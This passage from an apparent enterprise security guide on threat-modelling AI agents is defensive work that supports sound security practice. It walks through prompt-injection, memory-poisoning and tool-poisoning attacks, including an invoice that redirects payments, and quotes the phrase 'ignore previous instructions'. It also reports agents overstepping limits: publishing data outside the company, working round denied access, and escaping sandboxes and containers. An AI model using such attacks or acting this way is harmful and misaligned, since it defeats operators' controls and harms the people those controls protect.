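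Finally, the company needs to be able to roll back to the last approved model. It should keep that model with its instructions and settings, and practise the switch in advance. Further training is a less dependable way to remove a fault from a poisoned model. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), further fine-tuning on clean data did not remove a planted behaviour from a 14-billion-parameter model. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean training weakened a backdoor only slowly. It is safer to delete the suspect examples and train again from the clean base model. Rollback doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so the company also has to revoke every credential the faulty version could reach and review that version's past actions.

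## Risks that enter during deployment

An agent with a clean training history can still go wrong because of something it reads during deployment. An attacker who uses prompt injection only needs to get text in front of the agent, and anyone who knows an email address the agent monitors can do that. The attacker does not need access to the model, its training data or the enterprise's network.

### Instructions and data in one stream

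Web developers solved a similar-looking problem years ago. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the application's command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why language models have no such fix. The model receives the company's instructions, the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. A label such as "the following text is only data" is part of the same sequence. Suppliers can train a model to respect such labels, but training only makes this more likely, and software does not enforce it.

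An enterprise would want its model to follow some of the instructions it finds in documents. For example, a user might reasonably ask it to "follow the returns procedure in the attached file."

David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit its effects. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the agent has. If the business can't accept that risk, the task may not suit a language model.

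### From an invoice to a changed bank account

Suppose the invoice agent can read the accounts mailbox, edit vendor records and schedule payments. An attack could then run as follows:

1. An outsider emails an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier. It includes a note that the supplier has changed banks and that the vendor record needs updating before payment.
2. The harness puts the whole invoice into the model's context, next to the company's instructions.
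3. The model plans its work. Updating the record looks like a step towards paying the invoice, so the model includes it.
4. The model requests the change, and the harness passes the request to the vendor database with the agent's valid token.
5. The database confirms that the agent may edit vendor records and saves the new account number.
6. The supplier's next genuine payment goes to the attacker, while the agent reports that it has processed the day's invoices.

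The planted text resembles ordinary business, so a filter that looks for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss it. David C warns against relying on such filters because attackers can rephrase endlessly. Step 5 is the most dependable place to stop this attack. If the database requires a second person to confirm new bank details with the supplier, the change fails regardless of the model's output.

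### Willison's three conditions

Much of the concern about prompt injection is about data theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data to the attacker.

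An attacker can steal data by planting instructions for an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads content that an outsider could have written, and can send data outside the enterprise. Without outbound communication, the agent may still follow the instructions and collect the data, but the data stays inside.

Willison considers outbound communication the easiest of the three to remove without making the agent much less useful, but it is easy to overlook a route by which data can leave. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for office work, could contact only approved domains by default. These included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker can also have an account, and researchers showed that the agent could upload a user's files there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval, and opening such an email could trigger requests to outside servers that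 leaked data.

In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outbound requests. OpenAI says that planted instructions can still reach the model and affect its behaviour or accuracy. The invoice attack would also work without outbound communication, because it changes a record and takes no data. So would attacks that make an agent delete files, approve bad code or give its user a false answer. Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* describes a case from Check Point, a security company, in which an agent reviewing security logs treated planted text as an instruction and stopped recording the attackers' activity.

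A supplier's claim to have dealt with "the lethal trifecta" covers only part of the risk. The buyer should also ask which three conditions the supplier means, since TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* notes that analysts use the phrase for different sets of three.

### Memory and messages between agents

An enterprise can try to separate the conditions, for example by having one agent read outside email and another handle customer data. But stored memory and messages between agents can carry an attacker's text from one agent to another.

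Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into those notes. An ordinary prompt injection usually ends with the conversation, but a poisoned note can take effect weeks later, as David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. For example, a hostile invoice could lead the agent to note that a certain supplier never needs a purchase order. If the agent then pays a false invoice a month later, investigators won't find the cause in what it read that day.

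Kasabji says that mainly researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning so far. They are finding that it works, though. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, one of them through poisoned memory. An enterprise can prepare by recording the source of each note an agent stores, keeping different users' notes separate and deleting notes after a set time. A note that came from an outside document deserves no more trust than the document.

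Messages between agents carry a similar risk. Help Net Security describes how a compromised research agent could slip instructions into a report that a financial agent then trades on. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend authenticating every message between agents. Authentication prevents an attacker from impersonating an agent or altering its messages, but it doesn't help when a genuine agent reads a hostile web page and passes the contents on. The receiving agent should trust a message only as much as the least trustworthy source it draws on.

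### Two connectors that leaked

Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to software and data. An MCP server, a connector built on this standard, gives the model a list of available actions with a description of each. Because the model reads these descriptions, an attacker can also plant instructions in them, a technique called tool poisoning. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that, even without an attack, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

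The connector for GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, met all three of Willison's conditions by itself. It could read issues, which are reports that anyone can file on a public project. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes), through which data could leave. Help Net Security describes a case in which hidden instructions in a malicious issue hijacked an agent and led it to leak data from private repositories.

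Help Net Security also describes a fake package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. The package imitated an email connector and silently copied outgoing messages to an attacker's address.

The two cases need different defences. The GitHub connector worked as designed, but the attacker planted text that manipulated the model's behaviour. A model that resisted this text would have prevented the leak. The npm package was itself hostile and copied every email the model sent, so resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. The enterprise could only have caught the theft by checking the package before installing it or noticing where the copies went.

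Checking a connector is often difficult. Ox Security, which sells security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained code that runs on installation or import. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss much of the prompt injection and tool poisoning. Ox also found that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer can't verify the code.

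### How a read-only connector gains a write action

OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector. Suppose a company approves a connector that can only search and read tickets in its ticket system. The system's supplier issues only one kind of token, which permits both reading and writing, and nobody objects because the connector can't write.

In March the connector's publisher adds an action that edits tickets, but the company's records still describe the connector as read-only. The agent finds the new action on the list the next time it connects and can use it immediately. An instruction planted in a customer's ticket, which could previously distort a summary, can now make the agent close a complaint or change a refund.

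The company could have prevented this by approving individual actions instead of the whole connector. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them, and ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend an approved list of tools and versions. Neither measure is enough if the connector runs on the publisher's computers, because the publisher can change what an existing action does without changing its name. A read-only token would still protect the tickets from edits, because the ticket system would reject them, but the supplier in this example doesn't issue one. Such a token also wouldn't stop the connector from copying what it reads.

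### What the attack tests measured

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools directly were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a screen and 2.51% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the training recipe seemed to matter more than capability.

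Despite the low figure for Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded against it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. However, participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges, as someone writing to a support agent could.

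Attackers can also adapt to a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are users' own attempts to get round a model's rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

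Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching try to counter prompt injection through the wording of the prompt alone. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. When Nasr and colleagues tested these defences, ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers used ample computing power, which a casual attacker may lack. Still, a company that buys a defence because it did well on a fixed test has learned little about how it will fare against a determined attacker.

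*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. The competition data also include 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

The best recent result comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier checks each action before the agent performs it, and other software screens incoming text for planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review on and 19.03% with full access.

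If all 720 failed attacks were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario are hardly independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model rather than auto mode.

Weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack designed for auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports a claimed success rate of 80%. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that the attack succeeded in three or four out of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but even one success shows that the earlier result of zero out of 720 did not mean immunity.

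### Keeping untrusted data out of decisions

Since training and detection leave a gap, some designers try to limit what a deceived model can do. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how they fit together. For the invoice agent, the process could look like this:

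1. A privileged model sees only the employee's request and writes the plan, which is to read each invoice, extract the supplier and amount, look up the supplier and pay the account on file.
2. A quarantined model reads the invoice. It has no tools and can only return the supplier's name and the amount.
3. The interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the company's policy before every tool call.

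The note about a new bank can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without access to the invoice. If another task involved updating bank details, the policy could block any account number that came from an outside document. An attacker can still lie about the amount, so the company has to compare the invoice with the purchase order.

In AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks with what *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls comparable task performance. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that they completed a reasonable share of tasks only when every tool came with a full description of the data it returns. The privileged model needs these descriptions because it writes instructions for handling results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes writing them as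 a modest, one-time job, which may be optimistic for a company with hundreds of poorly documented internal tools. The design also suits some work badly, because nobody can write a fixed plan for a task like "deal with whatever this customer is asking for".

Detectors can sharply reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. In tests with GPT-4o, an older model, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that adding a detector cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 60.87% to 32.02%. In the same tests, spotlighting raised it to 66.23% and repeating the user's request raised it to 69.91%, but attacks adapted to these two defences have defeated them more than 95% of the time.

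A company that can't rebuild its agents can adopt a simpler rule, which David C credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, an outsider may submit an invoice but not edit vendor records, so an agent that has read that invoice may only draft a payment.

### Three causes of the same bad action

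Planted text isn't the only reason an agent might do something harmful. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked it. Anthropic mentions no attacker, but an investigator who saw only the attempted upload would have to consider three explanations:

- **Manipulated:** the agent had read a planted instruction to publish the report there.
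- **Mistaken:** the agent believed that the site was internal, or misunderstood the request.
- **Out of bounds:** the agent could tell that the site was public and used it anyway to finish the task.

Defences differ in which of these they address. The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Defence | Manipulated agent | Mistaken agent | Agent out of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting planted instructions | Helps until attackers adapt | No help | No help |
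| Fixing the plan before reading outside text | Helps a lot | Little help | Some help, if the agent can't replan |
| Clear scope and accurate information | Little help | Helps a lot | Helps |
| A permitted way to stop and report failure | Little help | Helps if the agent is unsure | Helps a lot |
| Separate check of each action | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Limits enforced by the affected system | Helps a lot | Helps a lot | Helps a lot |

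A separate check helps in all three cases because it judges the action itself. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who reviewed the same commands caught 13.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Auto mode still missed about one in nine of these commands. OpenAI advises against relying on such a check alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically. Task-limited credentials, approvals and outbound filtering have to protect against the dangerous actions it misses.

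The cause matters more for repairs. An investigator can rerun the task several times in an isolated copy of the environment, with and without the suspicious document. If the agent tries to publish the report only when the document is present, manipulation is the likely cause. If it also tries without the document, blocking the sender won't solve the problem, and the agent may try again the next time an upload fails.

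## How to write the threat model

Published frameworks can help a security team work out what might go wrong with an agent, but they concentrate on the deployed system. A team that uses only these frameworks may well overlook the supplier's training environment and the testing environment. A list of trust assumptions for all three environments can fill that gap.

### What the frameworks cover

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. The name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat, which a team considers at each trust boundary. For an internal package mirror, the questions might be:

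| Category | Question about the mirror |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could a workload publish a package under a trusted name? |
| Tampering | Could someone alter a package after its approval? |
| Repudiation | Could whoever misused the mirror plausibly deny it? |
| Information disclosure | Could one workload read what another has stored? |
| Denial of service | Could one workload's traffic stop everyone else's builds? |
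| Elevation of privilege | Could a credential for installing packages gain an administrator's rights? |

All six types of STRIDE threat happened in some form to OpenAI's package mirror in 2026. STRIDE therefore works for a test environment if someone includes that environment in the diagram. However, it has no category for a model that learned a bad habit in training. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) adds that STRIDE doesn't cover data poisoning or interactions between agents.

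Agents are also hard to place in a STRIDE diagram. Bishop Fox, a security firm, points out that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. It may be a trusted insider for one system and a possibly malicious outsider for another, so the team needs to consider it in each role.

MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes two catalogues of methods that attackers use. ATT&CK covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. OpenAI suggests using both alongside STRIDE. The catalogues are useful for checking that a threat model includes real attackers' methods. Since they describe attackers, they are less useful for cases that begin with a broken test task and no attacker, as several did in 2026.

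OWASP's list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), is more specific. Its ten entries are goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Most of the entries are based on real incidents. The entry on human trust is easy to forget because it concerns the approver. An agent's polished explanation can persuade that person to approve something harmful.

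The entry on rogue agents covers misalignment and self-directed action, so an agent that breaks out of a test would fit there. But the list is about applications, and no entry deals specifically with the training or test environment.

Huang's MAESTRO framework, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. A team looks for threats in each layer and then for threats that cross layers. For example, a planted instruction may enter through the model, affect the agent's plan and lead the agent to run a command on a server.

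MAESTRO is the only one of these frameworks with a layer for evaluation, and its data layer includes poisoned training data. The evaluation threats that Huang lists include rigged benchmarks, compromised monitoring tools and attacks that stop testing. These all harm the evaluation itself, and Huang does not list an agent that escapes the evaluation and harms someone else. The omission is understandable because he published the framework in February 2025, before the 2026 incidents.

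The frameworks overlap considerably. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* counts 39 threats in MAESTRO, 15 in a longer OWASP taxonomy and nine techniques in ATLAS, but the totals mostly reflect how finely each one divides the subject. Agentic Threat Modeling's *MAESTRO*, a reference guide, presents the layers as a complement to OWASP's taxonomy. For a single agent, it is probably enough to apply STRIDE at each boundary and then check against OWASP's ten entries. MAESTRO's layers are more useful when several agents pass work to one another.

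### Three measures of harm

OpenAI recommends three measures for comparing agent deployments. They are easy to confuse, so the exact definitions matter.

- The **reachable surface** covers which data and systems the agent can get into, what it can do there and where it can connect or send data.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm that remains possible after all enforced controls are counted.
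- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential result the agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a broad reachable surface, because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders. If a person has to approve every message, the agent can't send one by itself. But it has already read the records, and they could still leave by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

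Only enforced controls reduce the blast radius. An instruction such as "never contact customers" may make misbehaviour rarer, but it can't stop an agent that ignores it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in interim advice from August 2026 against relying only on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. It also wants organisations to count API keys, authenticated sessions and other access grants as part of the blast radius, since an agent that finds a working key can use everything the key gives access to.

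The total effect an agent can have before a person intervenes is often larger than the limit on a single action. Suppose the payment system lets the invoice agent pay up to £5,000 without approval. If nothing limits the number of payments, the agent could send out £1 million overnight by making 200 of them. A daily cap of £20,000 lowers the total, but it could still reach £60,000 over a long weekend if nobody checks until Tuesday.

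The next decision must also be independent. Approval from another copy of the agent's model doesn't count, because both copies may make the same mistake.

### From a diagram to a ranked list

The procedure below combines these measures with advice on assumptions from W3C and OWASP. The procedure and the table in the worked example do not appear in this form in any of these sources.

1. **Map the authority and data paths.** Start with the agent's task and draw everything that can influence the agent, every credential it holds and every system it can change. OpenAI suggests modelling keys, runtime, access gateways and tools separately before putting them together. Put training, testing and deployment on the same diagram, and draw each shared service only once, so that the connections through it are visible.
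2. **List the trust assumptions.** Go through the diagram and write down what has to be true for each boundary to hold. Words such as "only", "isolated", "read-only" and "tested" in design documents usually mark an assumption.
3. **Record the support for each assumption.** Note who asserts it, what the evidence is and how old it is. Then write down what follows if the assumption is false, and which independent control would limit the effect.
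4. **Rank the assumptions by maximum completed effect.** Ask what the agent could complete if the assumption were false and the proposed control were not yet in place. The ranking then shows which control to build first.
5. **Set triggers for review.** Decide in advance which changes reopen the model and who has to report them.

Step 1 is harder for agents than for ordinary software. Leath and Huang (2026) argue in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that an agent's trust boundaries are not static, because the model decides at runtime which ones to cross. Strictly speaking, the route a request takes varies, while the boundary between, for example, a database and a web page stays fixed. The diagram therefore has to include every route the tools allow, not just the expected one.

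Leath and Huang scanned a representative agent that had five tools and found 169 data flows. Four of their findings were missing checks where data passed from one component to another. Each would normally count as minor, but together they meant that input went unchecked all the way from the user to the database. Leath and Huang created both the scanner and the example, so this is an illustration and not an independent test.

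The ranking in step 4 leaves out likelihood, which most risk registers include. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is useful when a company has relevant data, but companies seldom have such data for agents. Published failure rates vary enormously with the harness, the task and the instructions, and an unsupported rating of "low" can put a disastrous effect at the bottom of the list. It is better to rank by effect first and use likelihood to choose between effects of similar size. Some ranking is unavoidable, since Leath and Huang's tool produced 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent.

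### Worked example: a coding agent and a shared mirror

A hypothetical software company has an agent that fixes bugs. The agent reads tickets, including some written by customers, installs packages from an internal mirror, and opens pull requests. Its model is GPT-6 Astra, which the company accesses over the network. The company tested the agent in a staging environment with separate servers and invented data, but staging uses the same mirror as production.

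OpenAI describes a similar agent that may propose code but not merge it. If the agent follows instructions in the repository to install an unapproved package and disable a security test, repository rules block both changes. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but that change doesn't reach production.

The team at the imaginary company also starts by assuming that the worst the agent can do is open a bad pull request, which a reviewer will reject. Its diagram shows two ways the agent could do more harm. The build servers test every pull request automatically, so they run the agent's code before a person has seen it. And if the agent's credential for the mirror also permits writing, the agent could replace a package that goes into the company's products.

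The table lists the assumptions with the largest effect at the top. The company's own records are invented.

| Trust assumption | Who asserts it | Evidence and date | If it is false | Independent control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment: the agent can only fetch packages from the mirror | Platform team | Set-up notes, February 2026; nobody has tried to write | Altered code enters products that customers run | Build servers reject any package whose digest is not on a list kept outside the mirror |
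| Testing: staging cannot affect production | Infrastructure team | Network diagram, May 2026, which shows the shared mirror | An agent under test alters code that customers run | Separate mirror for staging |
| Deployment: a pull request does nothing until someone merges it | Head of development | Merge rule, tested September 2026 | Agent's code runs on build servers and uses their credentials | No credentials or outside access for builds of unreviewed code |
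| Training: nobody planted a backdoor in the model | Supplier | None that the company can check | Wording in a ticket makes the agent send private code to an attacker | Outbound traffic only to approved destinations, enforced outside the agent's container |
| Training: the model did not learn to work around obstacles | Nobody | OpenAI's system card, September 2026: it looked for a way round denied access in 19% of staged runs | Agent uses any credential within reach when an installation fails | Credential that opens one repository and expires with the task |
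| Deployment: tickets contain only information | Nobody | Attacks succeeded against all 13 models in a 2026 competition | Agent proposes an unapproved package or a weaker security test | Repository rules that block both |
| Testing: good results in staging predict good work | Test lead | 300 tasks without a failure, October 2026 | Faulty fixes reach reviewers | Review by a person; no right to merge |

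The package mirror comes first because an altered package could reach customers without any further decision. An engineer could test in an afternoon whether the agent's credential allows it to write to the mirror. If it doesn't, the row gets the test result and a new date but stays at the top, because an unknown flaw in the mirror could still give the agent write access. OpenAI's agents became administrators of OpenAI's mirror through such a flaw.

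Nobody asserts two of the assumptions, which is a common problem. When everyone takes an assumption for granted, nobody owns it, so nobody will update it when new evidence appears. Published evidence already contradicts both of these assumptions, so the team should treat them as false and rely on the controls.

The backdoor row is different because the company has no access to the model's weights and so will probably never have good evidence of whether a backdoor exists. The company therefore has to rely entirely on the control, and the team should test it as if the backdoor existed.

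The test result in the bottom row is weaker evidence than it seems, because 300 clean tasks are still compatible with a 1% failure rate and staging may have been easier than real work. The row still belongs at the bottom because a person reviews every fix before it reaches customers.

With every control working, the maximum completed effect should fall to roughly what the team first assumed, which was a harmful pull request that waits for review. The agent can still read private code, so the effective blast radius also includes any data that could leave through an approved destination.

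### When controls fail together

A harmful package in the example would have to get past three controls. A repository rule permits only approved packages, the build server compares digests with a list, and a person reviews the change. Suppose each control fails in 5% of attempts and the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%, which is about 1 in 10,000 attempts.

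Now suppose that a shared fault defeats all three in 2% of attempts. For example, all three might depend on the same list of approved packages. If somebody adds a harmful package to that list, the rule permits it, the digest matches and the reviewer sees a tick next to its name. With *p* for the failure rate of each control and *s* for the rate of the shared fault, the chance that everything fails is

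*s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*³ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201

This is about 2%, or about 200 in 10,000 attempts. The percentages are invented, but a small shared fault would easily outweigh the protection from three fairly good controls even if the numbers were somewhat different.

The shared list also changes which improvements are worth paying for. The total failure rate is still about 2% if the company improves each control so that it fails in only 1% of attempts, or if it adds a fourth control that uses the same list. A fourth control that fails 5% of the time but shares nothing with the others brings the total down to about 0.1%.

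Real attacks exploit shared faults. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What the CSA's Shai-Hulud/Megalodon Post-Mortem Requires of AI Developer Security Teams, Now* describes a campaign in which attackers compromised a legitimate build pipeline, which then issued valid records of where the software came from. A company that checked both the signature and the build record might have counted two controls, although both relied on the same pipeline.

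To find shared faults, the team can check each pair of controls for one thing that would disable both. Common candidates are a shared administrator's account, host, configuration file or source of information, or an AI model that makes the judgements for both. In the example, the list of approved packages shouldn't be on the mirror, and the agent's credential shouldn't give access to the system that stores the list.

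The calculation treats each attempt separately, which can understate the risk because an agent can try many times. Even with fully independent controls and a failure rate of 0.0125%, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is about 71%. A shared fault, such as a wrong entry in a list, is different because it usually lets every attempt through until somebody corrects it. The British centre warns that agents can find weaknesses in the technical controls around them, so a company shouldn't count on agents missing such a fault for long.

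### When to reopen the model

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a procurement agent whose permissions an organisation reviewed only when it first deployed the agent. Over time, other agents came to trust its outputs. When an attacker compromised a minor tool in its workflow, the attacker gained the agent's access to contracts and payments. The original review may have been sound, but the system had changed since then.

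For the coding agent, the following should trigger a review of the affected rows:

- a new tool, action or outbound destination
- a new model version, or a change to the agent's instructions or memory
- wider access or less supervision
- a new shared service, or a change to who uses an existing one
- an incident at the supplier or a tester, or a correction to published test results
- an action that a control blocked and the model had not anticipated
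- evidence older than six months

The last interval is a judgement, and a company that changes its agents every week may need a shorter one. Evidence about test environments can also become outdated suddenly. In July 2026, for example, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during what AISI describes as a routine evaluation.

Software can handle some of this. Leath and Huang run their scanner on every pull request and show developers only the threats that the change introduces, which avoids repeating warnings. But the scanner reads only code and covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers. The production mirror belongs to the fourth, deployment infrastructure, so the scanner would miss an engineer's decision to connect staging to it. The infrastructure team has to report such changes itself.

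### Old access problems or a new source of attack

Security professionals disagree about whether agents bring new risk. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Agentic AI’s Next Breach Will Start in the API Path* explains how this happens. A team grants broad permissions so that a pilot runs smoothly, the pilot becomes part of daily work, and nobody takes responsibility for reviewing the access. Companies have made the same mistake with service accounts and forgotten API keys for years.

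Much evidence supports this view. In 2026, agents got into organisations through exposed credentials, weak passwords and neglected public systems, all of which would have let in a human attacker too. ASD's ACSC and its partners also want organisations to manage AI security within established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) takes the opposing view, stressing that no human directed the attack and that basic security hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. It recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with firm limits. TechRadar's *AI agents are about to make access control obsolete* goes further. It gives the example of a retailer's sales assistant that has no access to personal data but, without breaking any access rule, identifies individual customers by combining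 activity logs, support tickets and purchase histories.

That example is weaker evidence for a new source of attack than the incidents themselves. A human analyst with the same three sources could have done the same thing, and privacy specialists have long known that combined records can identify people. The example's author also co-founded Token Security, a company with an interest in the problem. In the incidents, agents chose targets that no criminal would have wanted, and they repeatedly found previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package mirror.

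The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of the threat model. The inherited-access view is largely right about weaknesses, and the opposing view is right about sources of harm. For the coding agent, they would lead to different models:

| Part of the model | If agents only inherit access problems | If agents are also a new source of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of harm | Criminals and careless staff who misuse the agent's access | The agent itself and other organisations' agents as well |
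| Credentials | Review them like those of any service account | Also consider what the agent could do by combining them |
| Unknown flaw in the mirror | Unlikely enough to accept | A row of its own, near the top |
| Staging | Matters if it holds real data or credentials | Matters if it shares anything with production |
| Training | No rows | Rows for backdoors and learned habits |
| Who could be harmed | The company and its customers | Outside organisations too |

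The last row comes from an argument in Infosecurity Magazine that companies should also consider whether their own agents could attack somebody else. This means an agent could attack an approved outbound destination as well as leak data to it.

A company short of time should start with the access its agents have inherited. Removing a permission reduces the maximum damage an agent can do, whether the cause is a criminal, a mistake or a habit the agent has learned. This works less well for the mirror, because the agent needs access to it to do its job and the danger may be a flaw nobody has found yet.

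## Isolation and network limits

The company in the worked example can limit what its coding agent would gain by finding an undiscovered flaw in the package mirror. Isolation separates the agent's code from the host machine, and network limits determine which other systems that code can contact. A company needs both, because an agent may be able to get past one without getting past the other. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents got online through a package mirror from inside their containers.

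### Processes, containers and virtual machines

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls every program's access to files, memory and the network. The common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in whether the agent's code shares the host's kernel.

A process sandbox runs the code as an ordinary program on the host, and the kernel blocks some of its requests, such as opening files outside one folder. A container also gives the code its own view of files, running programs and the network, but it still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts fast enough to create one for each task.

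| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | Faults that can let code out |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, and often some files | Rules that are too loose; kernel flaw |
| Container | Kernel | Access to host folders or to the container software's controls; flaw in that software; kernel flaw |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, through the hypervisor | Hypervisor flaw; shared folder; default password |

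None of these boundaries protects against a flaw in a service that the code is allowed to use. Code in a virtual machine with access to a vulnerable mirror can get out through that mirror, just as code in a container can.

Buyers shouldn't assume that a product described as sandboxed uses a virtual machine. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest providers typically use microVMs or a similar extra layer, but many open-source agents and developer tools run in ordinary containers, which are faster and more compatible.

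### How often models get out

Marchand and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, built a benchmark of 18 container escapes. In each task, they planted a known fault and told the agent to escape without telling it what the fault was. The container ran inside a virtual machine, which still confined any agent that escaped the container. Each model had five attempts at each task.

Claude Opus escaped in 49% of attempts, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku and 16% for the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Large models did well on faults that a specialist could exploit in under half an hour. On tasks of medium difficulty, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40% of the time, and no model solved any of the hardest tasks.

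Within two months of the benchmark's publication, its tasks were too easy to measure Claude Mythos Preview's ability. The later models could use 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so greater skill may not explain the whole improvement.

The 40% success rate is pooled over several tasks, so it could mean that a model exploits every fault in 40% of attempts, or that it exploits 40% of the faults every time. In the first case, five attempts at one fault would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. In the second, extra attempts wouldn't help. Trying again is cheap, since many of the runs cost about a dollar.

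These rates apply only when a known fault is present and nobody is watching, so they don't measure the chance of escape from a well-configured, up-to-date container. But the easiest tasks use mistakes that Marchand and colleagues consider common in real developer tools. While the researchers were building the benchmark, models also escaped in ways they had not planned, including through default login credentials left in the virtual machine, a mistake an ordinary IT department could also make.

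### Direct and transitive access

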